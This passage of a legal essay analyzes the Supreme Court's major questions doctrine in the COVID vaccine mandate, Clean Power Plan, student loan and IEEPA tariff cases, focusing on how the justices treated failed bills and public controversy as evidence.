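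States, businesses and religious groups sued at once. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended the rule the next day and confirmed the suspension on November 12. Judge Kurt Engelhardt's opinion in *BST Holdings, L.L.C. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2021) gave many reasons, most of them about whether the virus was a grave danger in every covered workplace and why OSHA had changed its position. In 2020 the agency had told another court that an emergency standard on COVID-19 was unnecessary.

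Engelhardt then turned to the major questions doctrine. He wrote that the rule used an old statute in a new way, would cost nearly $3 billion, and depended on medical judgments outside OSHA's competence. He said it also purported "to definitively resolve one of today's most hotly debated political issues", and cited the tobacco and assisted suicide cases in support.

Engelhardt's remark exaggerates what the rule did, since an emergency standard lasts about six months and this one let employers offer testing instead. It also extends what Kennedy wrote in 2006. Kennedy was describing a debate over assisted suicide that began years before Ashcroft's rule, while Engelhardt was describing a debate over the vaccine mandate itself, which he said had "roiled the country" that fall. If opposition to a rule can make the rule major, an agency loses power whenever it announces something unpopular enough,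 and opponents have a reason to generate controversy, as Deacon and Litman warn.

A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took over the combined lawsuits and revived the rule on December 17. On January 13, 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend it again.

The majority held that Congress had authorized OSHA to set workplace safety standards but not "broad public health measures". Because COVID-19 spreads at home, in schools and at sporting events, the majority considered it a hazard of daily life that people also face at work. OSHA could still regulate laboratories that handle the virus, or especially crowded workplaces. The majority had little doubt that the rule was major, because it encroached on the lives and health of so many employees, and therefore asked whether the statute "plainly" authorized it.

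Justices Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan replied that the rule "perfectly fits" the statute. The virus was a new hazard and a physically harmful agent, they wrote, and the majority did not dispute that it gravely endangered millions of employees. They added that nothing in the Act requires the danger to exist "only while on the workplace clock". Deacon and Litman make the same objection, arguing that people undeniably catch COVID-19 at work and that the Act does not limit OSHA to dangers unique to work. In their view, demanding plain authorization let the Court apply a limit that Congress had not written, as if Congress had needed to rule it out.

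That argument about the statute's text is persuasive. The majority's best answer is the practical concern that OSHA could regulate much of ordinary life through people's employers if any danger workers share with everyone else counted as occupational. But this concern is about the breadth of the agency's theory, and it would apply equally to a vaccine that nobody objected to.

### The Senate's vote of December 8

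The dissenters had cited a March 2021 law that gave OSHA money to protect workers from COVID-19. The majority answered that Congress passed this law six months before the mandate was announced. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Would President Biden Veto a CRA Resolution for the OSHA Mandate*, the majority added that the "most noteworthy action concerning the vaccine mandate by either House of Congress" was a Senate vote disapproving the rule.

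The vote took place under the Congressional Review Act, which allows Congress to cancel an agency's rule by a joint resolution. Like a bill, the resolution must pass both chambers and then needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The vote was 52 to 48 (Congressional Record, 2021), with all 50 Republicans and the Democrats Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Jon Tester of Montana in favor.

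The resolution stalled in the House, which Democrats controlled. The House received it on December 9 and held it "at the desk", according to LegiScan's *US HJR62* (2021), meaning that the resolution was not sent to a committee. Two weeks later, Republican Fred Keller tried to force a debate on an identical House version with the House's *H. Res. 859* (2021), which went to the Rules Committee. The White House had in any case signaled a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Care Briefing*, which called the Senate vote a mostly symbolic defeat.

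This vote probably shows little, if anything, about the meaning of a 1970 law. The senators of 2021 had not written the statute, and their resolution did not interpret it. The resolution declared that Congress disapproved the rule and that the rule should have no force. A senator could vote for that while believing that OSHA had the authority to issue the rule, and the two Democrats gave reasons compatible with that belief. The Associated Press reported that Manchin opposed any federal vaccine mandate for private businesses and that Tester's office cited Montana businesses' worries about their costs. Some Republicans came closer to a legal objection. In the Congressional Record, Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee called the mandate "severe Federal overreach", though people also use that phrase for policies that are lawful but unwise.

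The resolution's failure could as easily have supported OSHA. If a failed attempt to grant a power is evidence that an agency lacks it, a failed attempt to cancel a rule ought to be evidence that the agency may keep it. Breyer had made this argument in the tobacco case about bills to strip the FDA of authority. The majority in 2022 counted the Senate's vote against the rule but not the House's failure to vote. Deacon and Litman cite the legal scholar John Manning, who argues that judges committed to statutory text should rely only on language that passed both chambers and went to the President. Several justices in the majority usually profess that commitment, but the Senate's resolution never passed the House.

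The Congressional Review Act provides that if Congress does not enact a resolution of disapproval, no court may infer any intent of Congress from its action or inaction on the resolution. One could argue that the clause did not yet apply, since the resolution was technically still pending in the House. The majority's opinion does not mention the clause.

The Senate vote is better evidence that the rule was major than of what the statute meant. The rule mattered enough for every senator to vote on it, and they divided almost exactly by party. That is relevant if present political significance triggers the doctrine, but a rule for 84 million people would have been significant without any vote. Deacon and Litman write that political controversy was one of the main reasons the opinions treated the rule as major. That seems too strong for the majority opinion, which emphasized the number of people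 affected and the intrusion into their health.

It fits Justice Gorsuch's concurrence better. Writing also for Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito, he relied on the Senate's resolution and on Congress's failure to require vaccination or testing itself while it was passing other pandemic laws. Neither chamber had voted down such a requirement. The absence of a law is weaker evidence than a rejected bill, since members who believed that OSHA already had the power had no reason to propose a bill.

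### A mandate that survived

The justices decided *Biden v. Missouri* the same day. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that accept Medicare or Medicaid, the federal health insurance programs for older and poorer people, to have their staff vaccinated. The rule allowed medical and religious exemptions but, unlike OSHA's, it did not generally let workers choose weekly testing instead. It covered 10.4 million workers at 76,000 facilities, according to *Statement by CMS Administrator Chiquita Brooks-LaSure On the U.S. Supreme Court's Decision*. The Court allowed the rule by five votes to four.

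The statutory language in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) was no more specific than OSHA's. The Secretary may make regulations "necessary to the efficient administration" of his functions, and the majority said those functions include making sure that providers protect their patients' health and safety. None of this language mentions vaccines. Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had not clearly authorized the mandate, and he was right if the test is whether a statute names the disputed power.

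Public controversy cannot explain why the health-care mandate survived and the workplace mandate did not. Both concerned the same vaccines in the same winter, and people who objected to compulsory vaccination had as much reason to object in a hospital as in a warehouse. The majority upheld the health-care rule because it fit the Secretary's ordinary work. Facilities had long needed an infection control program to qualify for federal money, and vaccination requirements are common in health care. The Well News' *Supreme Court Blocks Vaccine Mandate for Large Businesses* quotes the majority's statement that the Secretary "routinely imposes conditions" on the qualifications and duties of health workers. The health-care rule was also a condition on federal funds, and it covered about an eighth as many people as the workplace rule.

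More than a dozen medical organizations also supported the health worker rule, joining the American Medical Association in briefs that the ruling cited, according to the AMA's *Vaccine requirement upheld, but only in health care facilities*. Support within the regulated profession made it easier to see the rule as normal medical practice, even though the public was divided.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted to block one mandate and allow the other. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have allowed both, and Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett would have blocked both. Roberts and Kavanaugh apparently accepted a vaccine mandate from an official responsible for protecting patients but not from an agency responsible for workplace safety.

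## Power plants: West Virginia v. EPA (2022)

In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), decided less than six months after the vaccine cases, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no authority to issue a climate rule for power plants. The rule had never taken effect. Roberts's majority opinion gave the major questions doctrine its name and openly counted rejected bills against the agency. Gorsuch wrote a concurrence that Alito joined, and Kagan dissented with Breyer and Sotomayor.

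### The Clean Power Plan

The Clean Air Act of 1970 contains one program for widespread pollutants and another for toxic ones. Section 111(d) applies to pollution from existing plants that neither program covers. The EPA identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has a proven record, taking account of cost and energy needs. It then calculates how far a plant could cut its pollution with that system, and the states write rules to meet the resulting limit. Before 2015 the EPA had used the section only a handful of times, for pollution such as acid mist from sulfuric acid production and gases from landfills.

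Congress wrote the Clean Air Act mainly for pollutants like lead, soot and smog. In 2007 the Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants too. The law professor Jonathan Adler, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay named after the case, writes that this ruling made it inevitable that greenhouse gases would be regulated.

In October 2015 the Obama administration's EPA applied section 111(d) to carbon dioxide from coal and gas plants in the Clean Power Plan. Burning coal more efficiently would have cut emissions only a little. Most of the plan's reductions would have come from what the agency called generation shifting, making less electricity at coal plants and more at gas plants, wind farms and solar installations. A coal company could run its plants less, build or invest in cleaner ones, or buy credits from companies that had cut their own emissions. The last option is a form of cap-and-trade,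 in which the government limits emissions and companies buy and sell the right to emit within the limit.

The EPA projected that coal could supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014, and it derived the limits for individual plants from projections like this one. No existing coal plant could have met its limit without some generation shifting. The agency expected compliance to cost $5 billion to $8 billion by 2030 and to bring benefits of $32 billion to $54 billion. It also expected dozens of coal plants to close.

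Twenty-seven states and other parties sued on the day the EPA issued the rule, and the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016. The Trump administration repealed the rule in 2019, arguing that section 111 allows only measures that a plant can take on its own site. An appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021, which formally revived the rule, but by then its targets were out of date and the Biden administration preferred to write a replacement. Roberts held that the Court could still hear the case because the government still defended generation shifting and might require it again. Kagan did not dispute that the Court could hear the case, but she saw no reason to decide on a rule that bound nobody.

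### Roberts's argument

Roberts began by reviewing the tobacco, assisted suicide, eviction and vaccine cases, along with a 2014 case in which the EPA had read the Act in a way that would have brought millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, under its permit rules. In each case, he wrote, the agency had some basis in the text, but common sense made it very unlikely that Congress had granted so much power in that way. He concluded that in "extraordinary cases" an agency must point to clear authorization.

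Roberts first cited the EPA's own practice as evidence that the case was extraordinary. For more than four decades, the agency had set limits under section 111 based on how cleanly a plant could operate. The government cited a 2005 mercury rule that had relied on trading. Roberts answered that the EPA had calculated the mercury limit from scrubbers that plants could install, while no equipment would have satisfied the Clean Power Plan. He reasoned that officials would presumably have used the power to shift generation earlier if they had it, so their failure to do so suggested that they did not.

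Roberts then argued that the plan turned section 111 into a different kind of regulation. Under the old approach, the EPA could require nothing more of a plant that already ran as cleanly as it could, but now the agency could decide that coal should have a smaller share of the market, perhaps almost none. It would have to judge how high electricity prices could go and how much change the grid could handle. The EPA itself had said in a budget request that forecasting the grid required expertise "not traditionally needed" in its rulemaking. Roberts thought it highly unlikely that Congress would leave the future of coal power to the discretion of any agency.

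Finally, Roberts wrote that the Court could not ignore that the EPA's new power "conveniently enabled it to enact a program" that Congress had "considered and rejected" multiple times. He took "considered and rejected" from the tobacco opinion, where the phrase supported an argument about laws Congress had passed. In his view, the Clean Power Plan was essentially a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon. Congress had consistently rejected proposals to add such a scheme to the Clean Air Act and had also declined to enact similar measures, such as a carbon tax.

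Roberts examined the words "best system of emission reduction" only after this. He conceded that generation shifting fits a dictionary definition of "system", but said that the word, out of context, is "an empty vessel". The government pointed out that the Act calls its acid rain trading program a "system". Roberts replied that Congress had set the cap for that program, whereas the EPA would choose the cap here. He also noted that when Congress gave section 111 its present form in 1990, it wrote trading into other parts of the Act but did not mention it in that section. He left open whether section 111 is limited to measures at individual plants, and held only that this plan exceeded the EPA's authority.

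### Four bills that did not pass

Roberts named four bills, two for each kind of measure, without describing what had happened to them:

- H.R. 2454, the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, would have set up a cap-and-trade program for power plants, manufacturers, refineries and other sources, according to EESI (2009), an environmental policy institute. The House passed it on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212, as the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) records. The Senate put it on its calendar, but LCV's *Climate Change and Clean Energy*, a scorecard by the League of Conservation Voters, reports that senators brought no companion bill to the floor that year.
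- S. 1733, the Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act of 2009, was the Senate's counterpart. It would have created a national cap-and-trade program and cut greenhouse gases by 83% by 2050, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act*. The environment committee approved it by 11 votes to 1 in November 2009 (Congressional Digest's *Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act* (2009) gives the vote), but it never became law.
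- H.R. 3242, the Save Our Climate Act of 2011, would have taxed fuels at $10 for each ton of carbon dioxide they produce, with annual increases. All 23 of its sponsors were Democrats, and it died in the House committee that handles taxes, as LegiScan's *US HB3242* shows.
- S. 332, the Climate Protection Act of 2013, came from Senators Bernie Sanders and Barbara Boxer. It would have charged fossil fuel producers and importers $20 a ton, rising 5.6% a year for ten years, according to Legal Planet's *Sanders/Boxer carbon tax* (2013), a post on an environmental law blog. Columbia SIPA's *S.332* (2013) adds that the EPA would have imposed the fee and that households would have received three fifths of the money. It did not become law either.

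The House held the only floor vote on any of these bills, and it voted in favor, so neither chamber voted any of them down. Roberts was right that Congress had declined to enact them, because a bill that passes only one chamber is not law. But "rejected" suggests a decision that Congress did not make.

The Court seems to have given weight to a vote in one chamber of Congress when it went against the agency, but not when it went the other way. In the workplace vaccine case in January 2022, the majority relied in part on the Senate's vote against the rule, although the House had not acted. In June it counted cap-and-trade as rejected, although the House had voted for it and the Senate had not acted.

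The bills also differ from the plan. H.R. 3242 would have amended the tax code and given the EPA no new power over power plants. A fee like the one in S. 332 makes coal more expensive but does not set how much coal power is produced. The two bills of 2009 are much closer to the plan, and Roberts had grounds for the comparison, since the EPA had called emissions trading "an integral part" of its analysis. But H.R. 2454 would have covered far more than electricity. LCV describes it as the first economy-wide cap on greenhouse gases to pass either chamber. A senator who thought it too expensive for factories and refineries might have accepted a limit on power plants alone. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act*, S. 1733 would even have confirmed the EPA's right to regulate coal plants under the Clean Air Act, so its sponsors evidently thought the agency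 already had some power over those plants.

Adler cites a count of over 200 proposals to regulate greenhouse gases between 1999 and 2007, none of which passed. The number of attempts shows that members of Congress thought the subject important, but not what each proposal would have added to section 111 or why it failed.

### The debate over assisted suicide, reused

Roberts ended his discussion of the bills with the sentence from *Gonzales v. Oregon*. He wrote that the importance of the issue and the "earnest and profound debate across the country" over the EPA's basic scheme made the claimed delegation "all the more suspect".

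To make Kennedy's sentence fit, Roberts had to change its subject from a medical practice to a method of regulation, "the same basic scheme EPA adopted". His only evidence of a debate comparable to the state campaigns over assisted suicide was the bills in Congress. Kennedy had not tied the debate to failed bills. Roberts did not cite polls, state laws or the split between the parties, although his own account of the lawsuit described 27 states suing and two administrations reversing their predecessors.

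The sentence also serves a different purpose in the new opinion. Kennedy mentioned the debate only after rejecting the Attorney General's claim on the text, while Roberts cited it before analyzing the text, as the last of his reasons for demanding clear authorization. An agency that might have won under an ordinary reading can lose once a court demands clear authorization, so a debate that helps justify that demand can help decide the case.

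### Gorsuch and the workaround

Gorsuch made the role of politics explicit by putting political significance first among the signs he drew from precedent that a question is major. On his account, the doctrine applies when an agency claims power to resolve a matter of great political significance or to "end" an earnest and profound debate. His other triggers were economic size and intrusion into an area of state law.

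Gorsuch treated legislative debate over an issue as a sign that the question is major, and he cited two earlier cases. In one, the Attorney General had moved against assisted suicide while some states were considering whether to permit it. In the other, OSHA had issued its vaccine rule while Congress and state legislatures were debating mandates. He also wrote that the Court has found it "telling" when Congress considered and rejected bills to authorize something like the agency's policy, because the agency may then be trying to "work around" the legislative process.

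Gorsuch based his worry about workarounds on the Constitution, arguing that the framers deliberately made it difficult to pass a law. This forces a majority to bargain with the minority, gives laws broad support, makes them more stable and leaves room for states to try their own policies. If an agency can adopt a policy that Congress would not pass, the President's party gets its way without bargaining, and the next President can reverse the policy. He thought this had happened with the Clean Power Plan, and cited a lower-court opinion that quotes the President as saying "if Congress won't act soon . . . I will".

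The history of the plan supports his point about stability, since one administration issued it and the next repealed it. But the EPA was working around Congress only if it lacked the power in the first place. If Congress granted that power in 1970, it did so in a bill that both chambers passed and the President signed, and an agency that uses the power is carrying out the law. A President might ask for a new statute even if the old one is still useful, because a new statute could cover more industries and a later President could not repeal it by regulation. The difficulty of lawmaking also protects existing laws, since opponents who can block a new bill may be unable to repeal or narrow an old one. A court that reads the old law more narrowly because the new bill failed brings them closer to that result.

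In a footnote, Gorsuch responded to the complaint that failed bills are no evidence of an old law's meaning. He wrote that the Court had used them only for the "antecedent question" of whether the EPA's action was major. He added that the dissenters also looked beyond the statute on that question when they asked whether a policy matched an agency's expertise.

The distinction is reasonable, but it fits Gorsuch's version of the doctrine better than Roberts's. As Legal Planet's *Whose Major Questions Doctrine?* points out, Gorsuch wants to keep Congress from accidentally giving away too much of its power, while Roberts is concerned with agencies that take more than Congress gave them. For Gorsuch, a heated debate can show that legislators ought to settle a subject, and it hardly matters when the debate began. Roberts relied in part on "a practical understanding of legislative intent", and a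 bill from 2009 is poor evidence of what legislators intended in 1970 or 1990. The EPA's expertise is better evidence because legislators could consider it when they wrote the law.

### Kagan's dissent

Kagan thought the text was broad but not vague. Congress had told the EPA to find the "best system", and the parties did not dispute that generation shifting was the most effective and efficient way to cut carbon dioxide from power plants. Unlike other sections of the Act, section 111(d) does not confine the agency to the best "technology". In 1977 Congress required a "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones, and in 1990 it dropped the requirement for new plants too.

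Justice Kagan, in dissent, read the precedents as ordinary statutory interpretation. In each case, she argued, an agency had acted outside its usual field and its policy conflicted with the rest of the statute. For example, if the FDA had authority over tobacco, it would have had to declare cigarettes safe or ban them. She saw neither problem in the Clean Power Plan, because limiting pollution from power plants is the EPA's normal work and the majority had identified no provision that the plan contradicted.

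Kagan also disputed the size and novelty of the plan. The power industry had beaten the plan's national target without it, mostly by shifting generation, and when the Trump administration repealed the plan, it acknowledged that the repeal would probably make no difference. The EPA had allowed emissions trading in earlier rules, including one for waste incinerators in the 1990s. Every rule that raises the cost of running coal plants shifts generation, because grid operators use cheaper electricity first. A requirement to capture carbon at each plant would have fit the majority's idea of traditional regulation, yet it might have closed more coal plants than the Clean Power Plan. This is a good answer to the fear that the EPA could eliminate coal, but a weaker answer to the point that the agency had never before calculated a limit from generation shifting.

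Justice Kagan replied briefly in dissent that the choice of the Congress that passed the law counts, "not any later one's", so the majority should have ignored the failure of cap-and-trade. By the same rule, she wrote, she should ignore Congress's failure to pass bills barring the EPA from carrying out the Clean Power Plan.

An earlier proposal on that side, the draft Energy Tax Prevention Act of 2011, would have barred the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act to address climate change, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Section-by-Section Summary*. It did not become law. As in Breyer's tobacco dissent, the failed bills support opposite inferences, and drawing both would mean concluding that the EPA both had and lacked the same authority. The majority did not answer Kagan on this point.

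Her argument is less effective against Gorsuch's footnote. Failed bills on both sides cancel out as evidence of what section 111 means, but they still show that people care about the subject, and if anything two sets of failed bills show more controversy than one. On that view, though, even a failed bill to strip the EPA of power would help make the question major, and the agency would then need clearer authorization than before.

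Kagan also pointed out that the tobacco decision had rested on enacted laws, whereas no law conflicted with the Clean Power Plan. She recalled that when the Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases are pollutants, it said later Congresses' failure to enact emission limits "tells us nothing" about what the Act meant.

### What the result rested on

Roberts gave three reasons when he first called this a major questions case: the EPA had claimed a transformative new power, found it in a minor and seldom used provision, and adopted a program that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact. The failed bills were therefore among his stated reasons, but he spent little more than a paragraph on them and the debate, compared with about seven pages on novelty, the change in the kind of regulation, and expertise.

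The Trump administration's repeal of the plan helps show how much the rejected bills added to the argument. In 2019 the EPA concluded that the plan raised a major question. According to Roberts's summary, the agency reasoned that the plan would have had billions of dollars of impact, that no earlier rule under section 111 had relied on generation shifting, and that the same theory would let the agency restructure any industry. The summary does not mention rejected bills or public controversy. A court could have reached the same result on the EPA's grounds alone, and this majority very probably would have.

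Controversy also fails to explain which kind of limit the Court rejected. Any serious limit on carbon from coal plants would divide the parties, whichever method the EPA chose. Yet the ruling left the agency free to regulate those emissions, and Adler thinks it could still try to require plants to burn some natural gas alongside coal, or to capture their carbon. The Court objected to a limit that plants could meet only by giving up part of their business or subsidizing someone else's. That objection is about the structure of section 111 and doesn't depend on whether Congress had ever considered a climate bill.

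Adler thought the EPA had overreached but still found the majority's reasoning thin. He wrote that it relied more on the agency's past practice and on congressional inaction than on the statute's text, although there were textual arguments against the plan. In his view, the Court should have asked whether Congress had delegated this power, and required stronger evidence for broader and newer claims. He warned that a threshold test of whether a case is "major" invites "politically contingent inquiries" for which judges have no special competence.

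## Student debt and tariffs: Biden v. Nebraska (2023) and Learning Resources v. Trump (2026)

A year after the power plant case, Roberts again quoted the phrase "earnest and profound debate", this time in his opinion against a plan to cancel student loans. In 2026 he applied the major questions doctrine to President Trump's tariffs without mentioning any debate, although the Senate had voted several times to end the emergencies on which Trump had based tariffs.

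### The loan program

In 2003, during the Iraq war, Congress passed the HEROES Act to protect people with student loans in wars and national emergencies. It lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid programs. In August 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would use this power, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as the emergency, to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received federal grants for low-income students. The plan would have cost about $430 billion.

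Six states sued, and in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the program. Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the text. He reasoned that to modify a rule is to change it modestly, but the Secretary had written a new forgiveness program. The power to waive did not authorize the program either, because the Secretary had done much more than lift existing requirements. Earlier uses of the Act had been far smaller. Roberts concluded that the Act did not authorize the program under ordinary interpretation, so the program could not meet a demand for clear authorization either.

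Roberts rejected the government's argument that courts should read an emergency law generously because its "whole point" was to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happened. Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Congress had deliberately chosen broad words because a large emergency may need a large response.

### What eighty bills prove

To show that the country was divided over student debt, Roberts cited a Forbes article that counted more than 80 "student loan forgiveness bills and other student loan legislation" in the Congress of 2019–2020. He also quoted an August 2022 Washington Post report that called the questions raised by loan cancellation "personal and emotionally charged". He repeated the phrase from *Gonzales v. Oregon* and concluded that a decision of this size, on a matter of such debate, belonged to Congress or to an agency with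 a clear delegation.

The count of student loan bills is weaker evidence than the four bills in the power plant case, which Roberts at least named. As described, the count includes bills that had nothing to do with forgiveness. A bill to simplify repayment, or to forgive the loans of one profession, does not show what Congress thought of canceling debt for most borrowers. Even a bill for general cancellation would have left open whether the Secretary may cancel debt in an emergency.

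A count also gives every bill the same weight, though introducing one takes a single member and no vote. Members introduced well over 10,000 bills in that Congress, so 80 is less than 1%. The count does show that student debt was under active discussion and that Congress had not overlooked it. Roberts cited it mainly to show this, and he did not say that Congress had voted the program down. But the $430 billion at stake is much better evidence of the subject's importance than the 80 bills are.

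The Post's report has a different weakness, which it shares with Judge Engelhardt's remark about the vaccine mandate. It appeared a week after the administration announced its plan and described the reaction to that plan.

Roberts made a better argument when he contrasted this dispute with the Act's easy passage in 2003, which he described as unanimous. If legislators had thought they were authorizing the cancellation of hundreds of billions of dollars in loans, someone would presumably have objected. This inference at least concerns the Congress that wrote the law. But it is not decisive, since legislators may agree easily on emergency powers because nobody yet knows how an official will use them.

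Congress eventually voted on the program itself. In spring 2023 both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval under the Congressional Review Act, and President Biden vetoed it in June, about three weeks before the Court ruled. Passage by both chambers showed stronger opposition than the workplace vaccine resolution, which the Senate passed but the House never took up. But the 2023 resolution did not become law, so the Review Act's clause on failed resolutions applied to it too.

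### The babysitter

Barrett joined Roberts's opinion in full but wrote a concurrence to explain how a textualist could accept the doctrine. Textualists try to give a statute the meaning a reasonable reader would take from its words. A judge who rejects the best reading because it grants too much power seems to be making policy. To address this, Barrett treated the size of the power as part of the context in which people read the words.

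Barrett gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The trip fits the parent's words, since the children presumably enjoyed it. But Barrett thought a reasonable listener would not take the instruction to permit the trip without some further sign, such as tickets left on the counter, mention of a large budget for the weekend, or a history of the babysitter taking the children on such trips. In the same way, she argued, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress expects Congress to make the most important policy decisions itself.

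Controversy has at most a small place in this account, because a listener interprets an instruction in light of what both sides knew when the speaker gave it. If the parents had argued for weeks in front of the babysitter over whether the children were old enough for amusement parks, the babysitter could infer that a vague remark about fun had not settled the argument. If the parents began to quarrel only after the babysitter had booked the hotel, their quarrel would show that at least one of them disliked the decision, but it would not change what the remark had meant. The bills of 2019–2020 and the newspaper report of 2022 resemble the later quarrel, because Congress chose the words "waive or modify" in 2003.

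A defender of Roberts could plausibly answer that a later quarrel is still indirect evidence, because people who fight over a trip today would probably have thought it a serious matter last week, and mass debt cancellation would have been contentious in 2003 too. But the babysitter can see that a night in a hotel is a serious matter without a quarrel over it, and the cost of the loan program showed that it was serious without any evidence of political controversy.

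### Whether the example is common sense

Gorsuch attacked the example in his concurrence to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case. He pointed out that rollercoasters and hotels are fun, so the meaning of "fun" cannot rule out the trip. In his view, the answer comes from a rule about delegated power, that someone who acts for another person needs clear permission to do something extraordinary. To test this, he applied the same words to different people. If one parent says them when leaving the children with the other parent, the trip may well be fine. The answer is also not obvious in a kibbutz, where a community raises its children together.

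Gorsuch traced the rule through old cases on private agents. In 1827 an English court held that a man authorized to act "generally" in another's affairs could not accept certain debts, because the document granting his authority did not expressly allow it. In 1841 a court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. An American court held in 1870 that an agent with power to sell casks of whiskey could not guarantee the buyer against their later seizure.

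In these cases, as Gorsuch describes them, judges asked whether the act was unusual for an agent in that line of business, not whether anyone was arguing about it. A loan to a mine could be extraordinary even if everyone thought it wise, and a routine sale of whiskey was within the agent's power even if the neighbors disapproved of drinking. The history therefore supports requiring clear permission for extraordinary acts, but it gives no particular support to treating controversy as a sign that an act is extraordinary.

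He also objected that Barrett had offered no evidence about what people expect when they read a delegation. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum had provided some evidence by asking ordinary Americans whether various things the babysitter might do would violate versions of the babysitter's instruction. Most participants did not think the amusement park trip did.

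This result counts against the claim that the limit goes without saying. It is consistent with a weaker claim, since people can think a decision extravagant without thinking that it broke an instruction, and a parent might dismiss the babysitter for poor judgment alone. The survey also cannot test the constitutional half of Barrett's argument, because families have no equivalent of Article I, which gives legislative power to Congress. Barrett relied on that half in 2026. She called Gorsuch's criticism an attack on a straw man and said she had never claimed that common sense alone explained all the cases, because the context also included background legal conventions and the structure of the Constitution. She accepted the old agency cases as evidence of such a convention, but denied that they gave the Court a rule for overriding a statute's most natural meaning.

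### Tariffs by emergency order

The tariff case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). When the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, the Act lets him, among other things, block foreign property, prohibit foreign transactions, and "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. The Act does not mention tariffs or duties.

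In early 2025 President Trump declared two emergencies, one over drug trafficking and one over trade deficits. In response to drug trafficking, he imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In response to trade deficits, he imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He then changed the rates often. Within one week in April he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion before the Court ruled, according to law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

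Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote for the majority, with Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. They agreed on these points about the text:

- Congress uses words like "duty" or "surcharge" when it lets the President set tariffs, and it usually caps the rate, limits the duration or requires an investigation first.
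- Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word includes a power to tax.
- IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the Act unconstitutional.
- No President had used the Act for tariffs in nearly fifty years.

Kagan wrote a separate opinion, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson. She noted that the Act combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue. She thought this was enough to decide the case and declined to join the part of Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine. Only three justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, supported that part.

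Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that the Act undisputedly lets the President ban a country's goods. On the majority's reading, he wrote, the President could block all imports from China but could not charge one dollar on them. Roberts answered that the power to impose tariffs differs in kind from the power to ban imports, because tariffs take money from domestic importers for the Treasury. His answer depends on treating tariffs mainly as taxes. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*, considers that the better view, though he observes that tariffs concern other nations as well as domestic taxpayers.

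### Significance measured in trillions

The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine had to show that the power to impose tariffs was important enough to trigger it. Roberts relied on the sums involved, precedent and the constitutional status of the power. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said that trade agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts compared these figures with $430 billion for student loan forgiveness and nearly $50 billion for the eviction ban, and wrote that the stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases."

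He added that no earlier President had claimed this power under the Act. He also said that the power was part of Congress's control over taxation, which he thought Congress was especially unlikely to give the President through vague words. He referred to the tariffs' "economic and political consequences" but measured the political consequences by what the administration said was at stake for the country. He did not cite a poll, a newspaper, a count of bills or a vote. He did not use the phrase "earnest and profound debate" in his analysis, although he relied throughout on the two cases in which he had quoted it.

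The $4 trillion and $15 trillion figures came from the government, which was defending the tariffs. Governments ordinarily stress a policy's benefits when they defend it in court, but under the major questions doctrine those claims can become evidence that the policy needed clearer authority. The first figure is a projected effect on the deficit, and the second is the hoped-for value of agreements with other countries. Neither is a compliance cost like the one Roberts cited in the power plant case, so the comparison is loose, but the tariffs would have been larger than the earlier programs by almost any measure.

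Kavanaugh accepted in one sentence that the tariffs were of major economic and political significance, but he thought that the history of tariffs made the authorization clear and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. All six justices who discussed the doctrine and accept it therefore treated the tariffs as major, and none of them needed evidence of public controversy to do so.

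### The bill and the votes they could have cited

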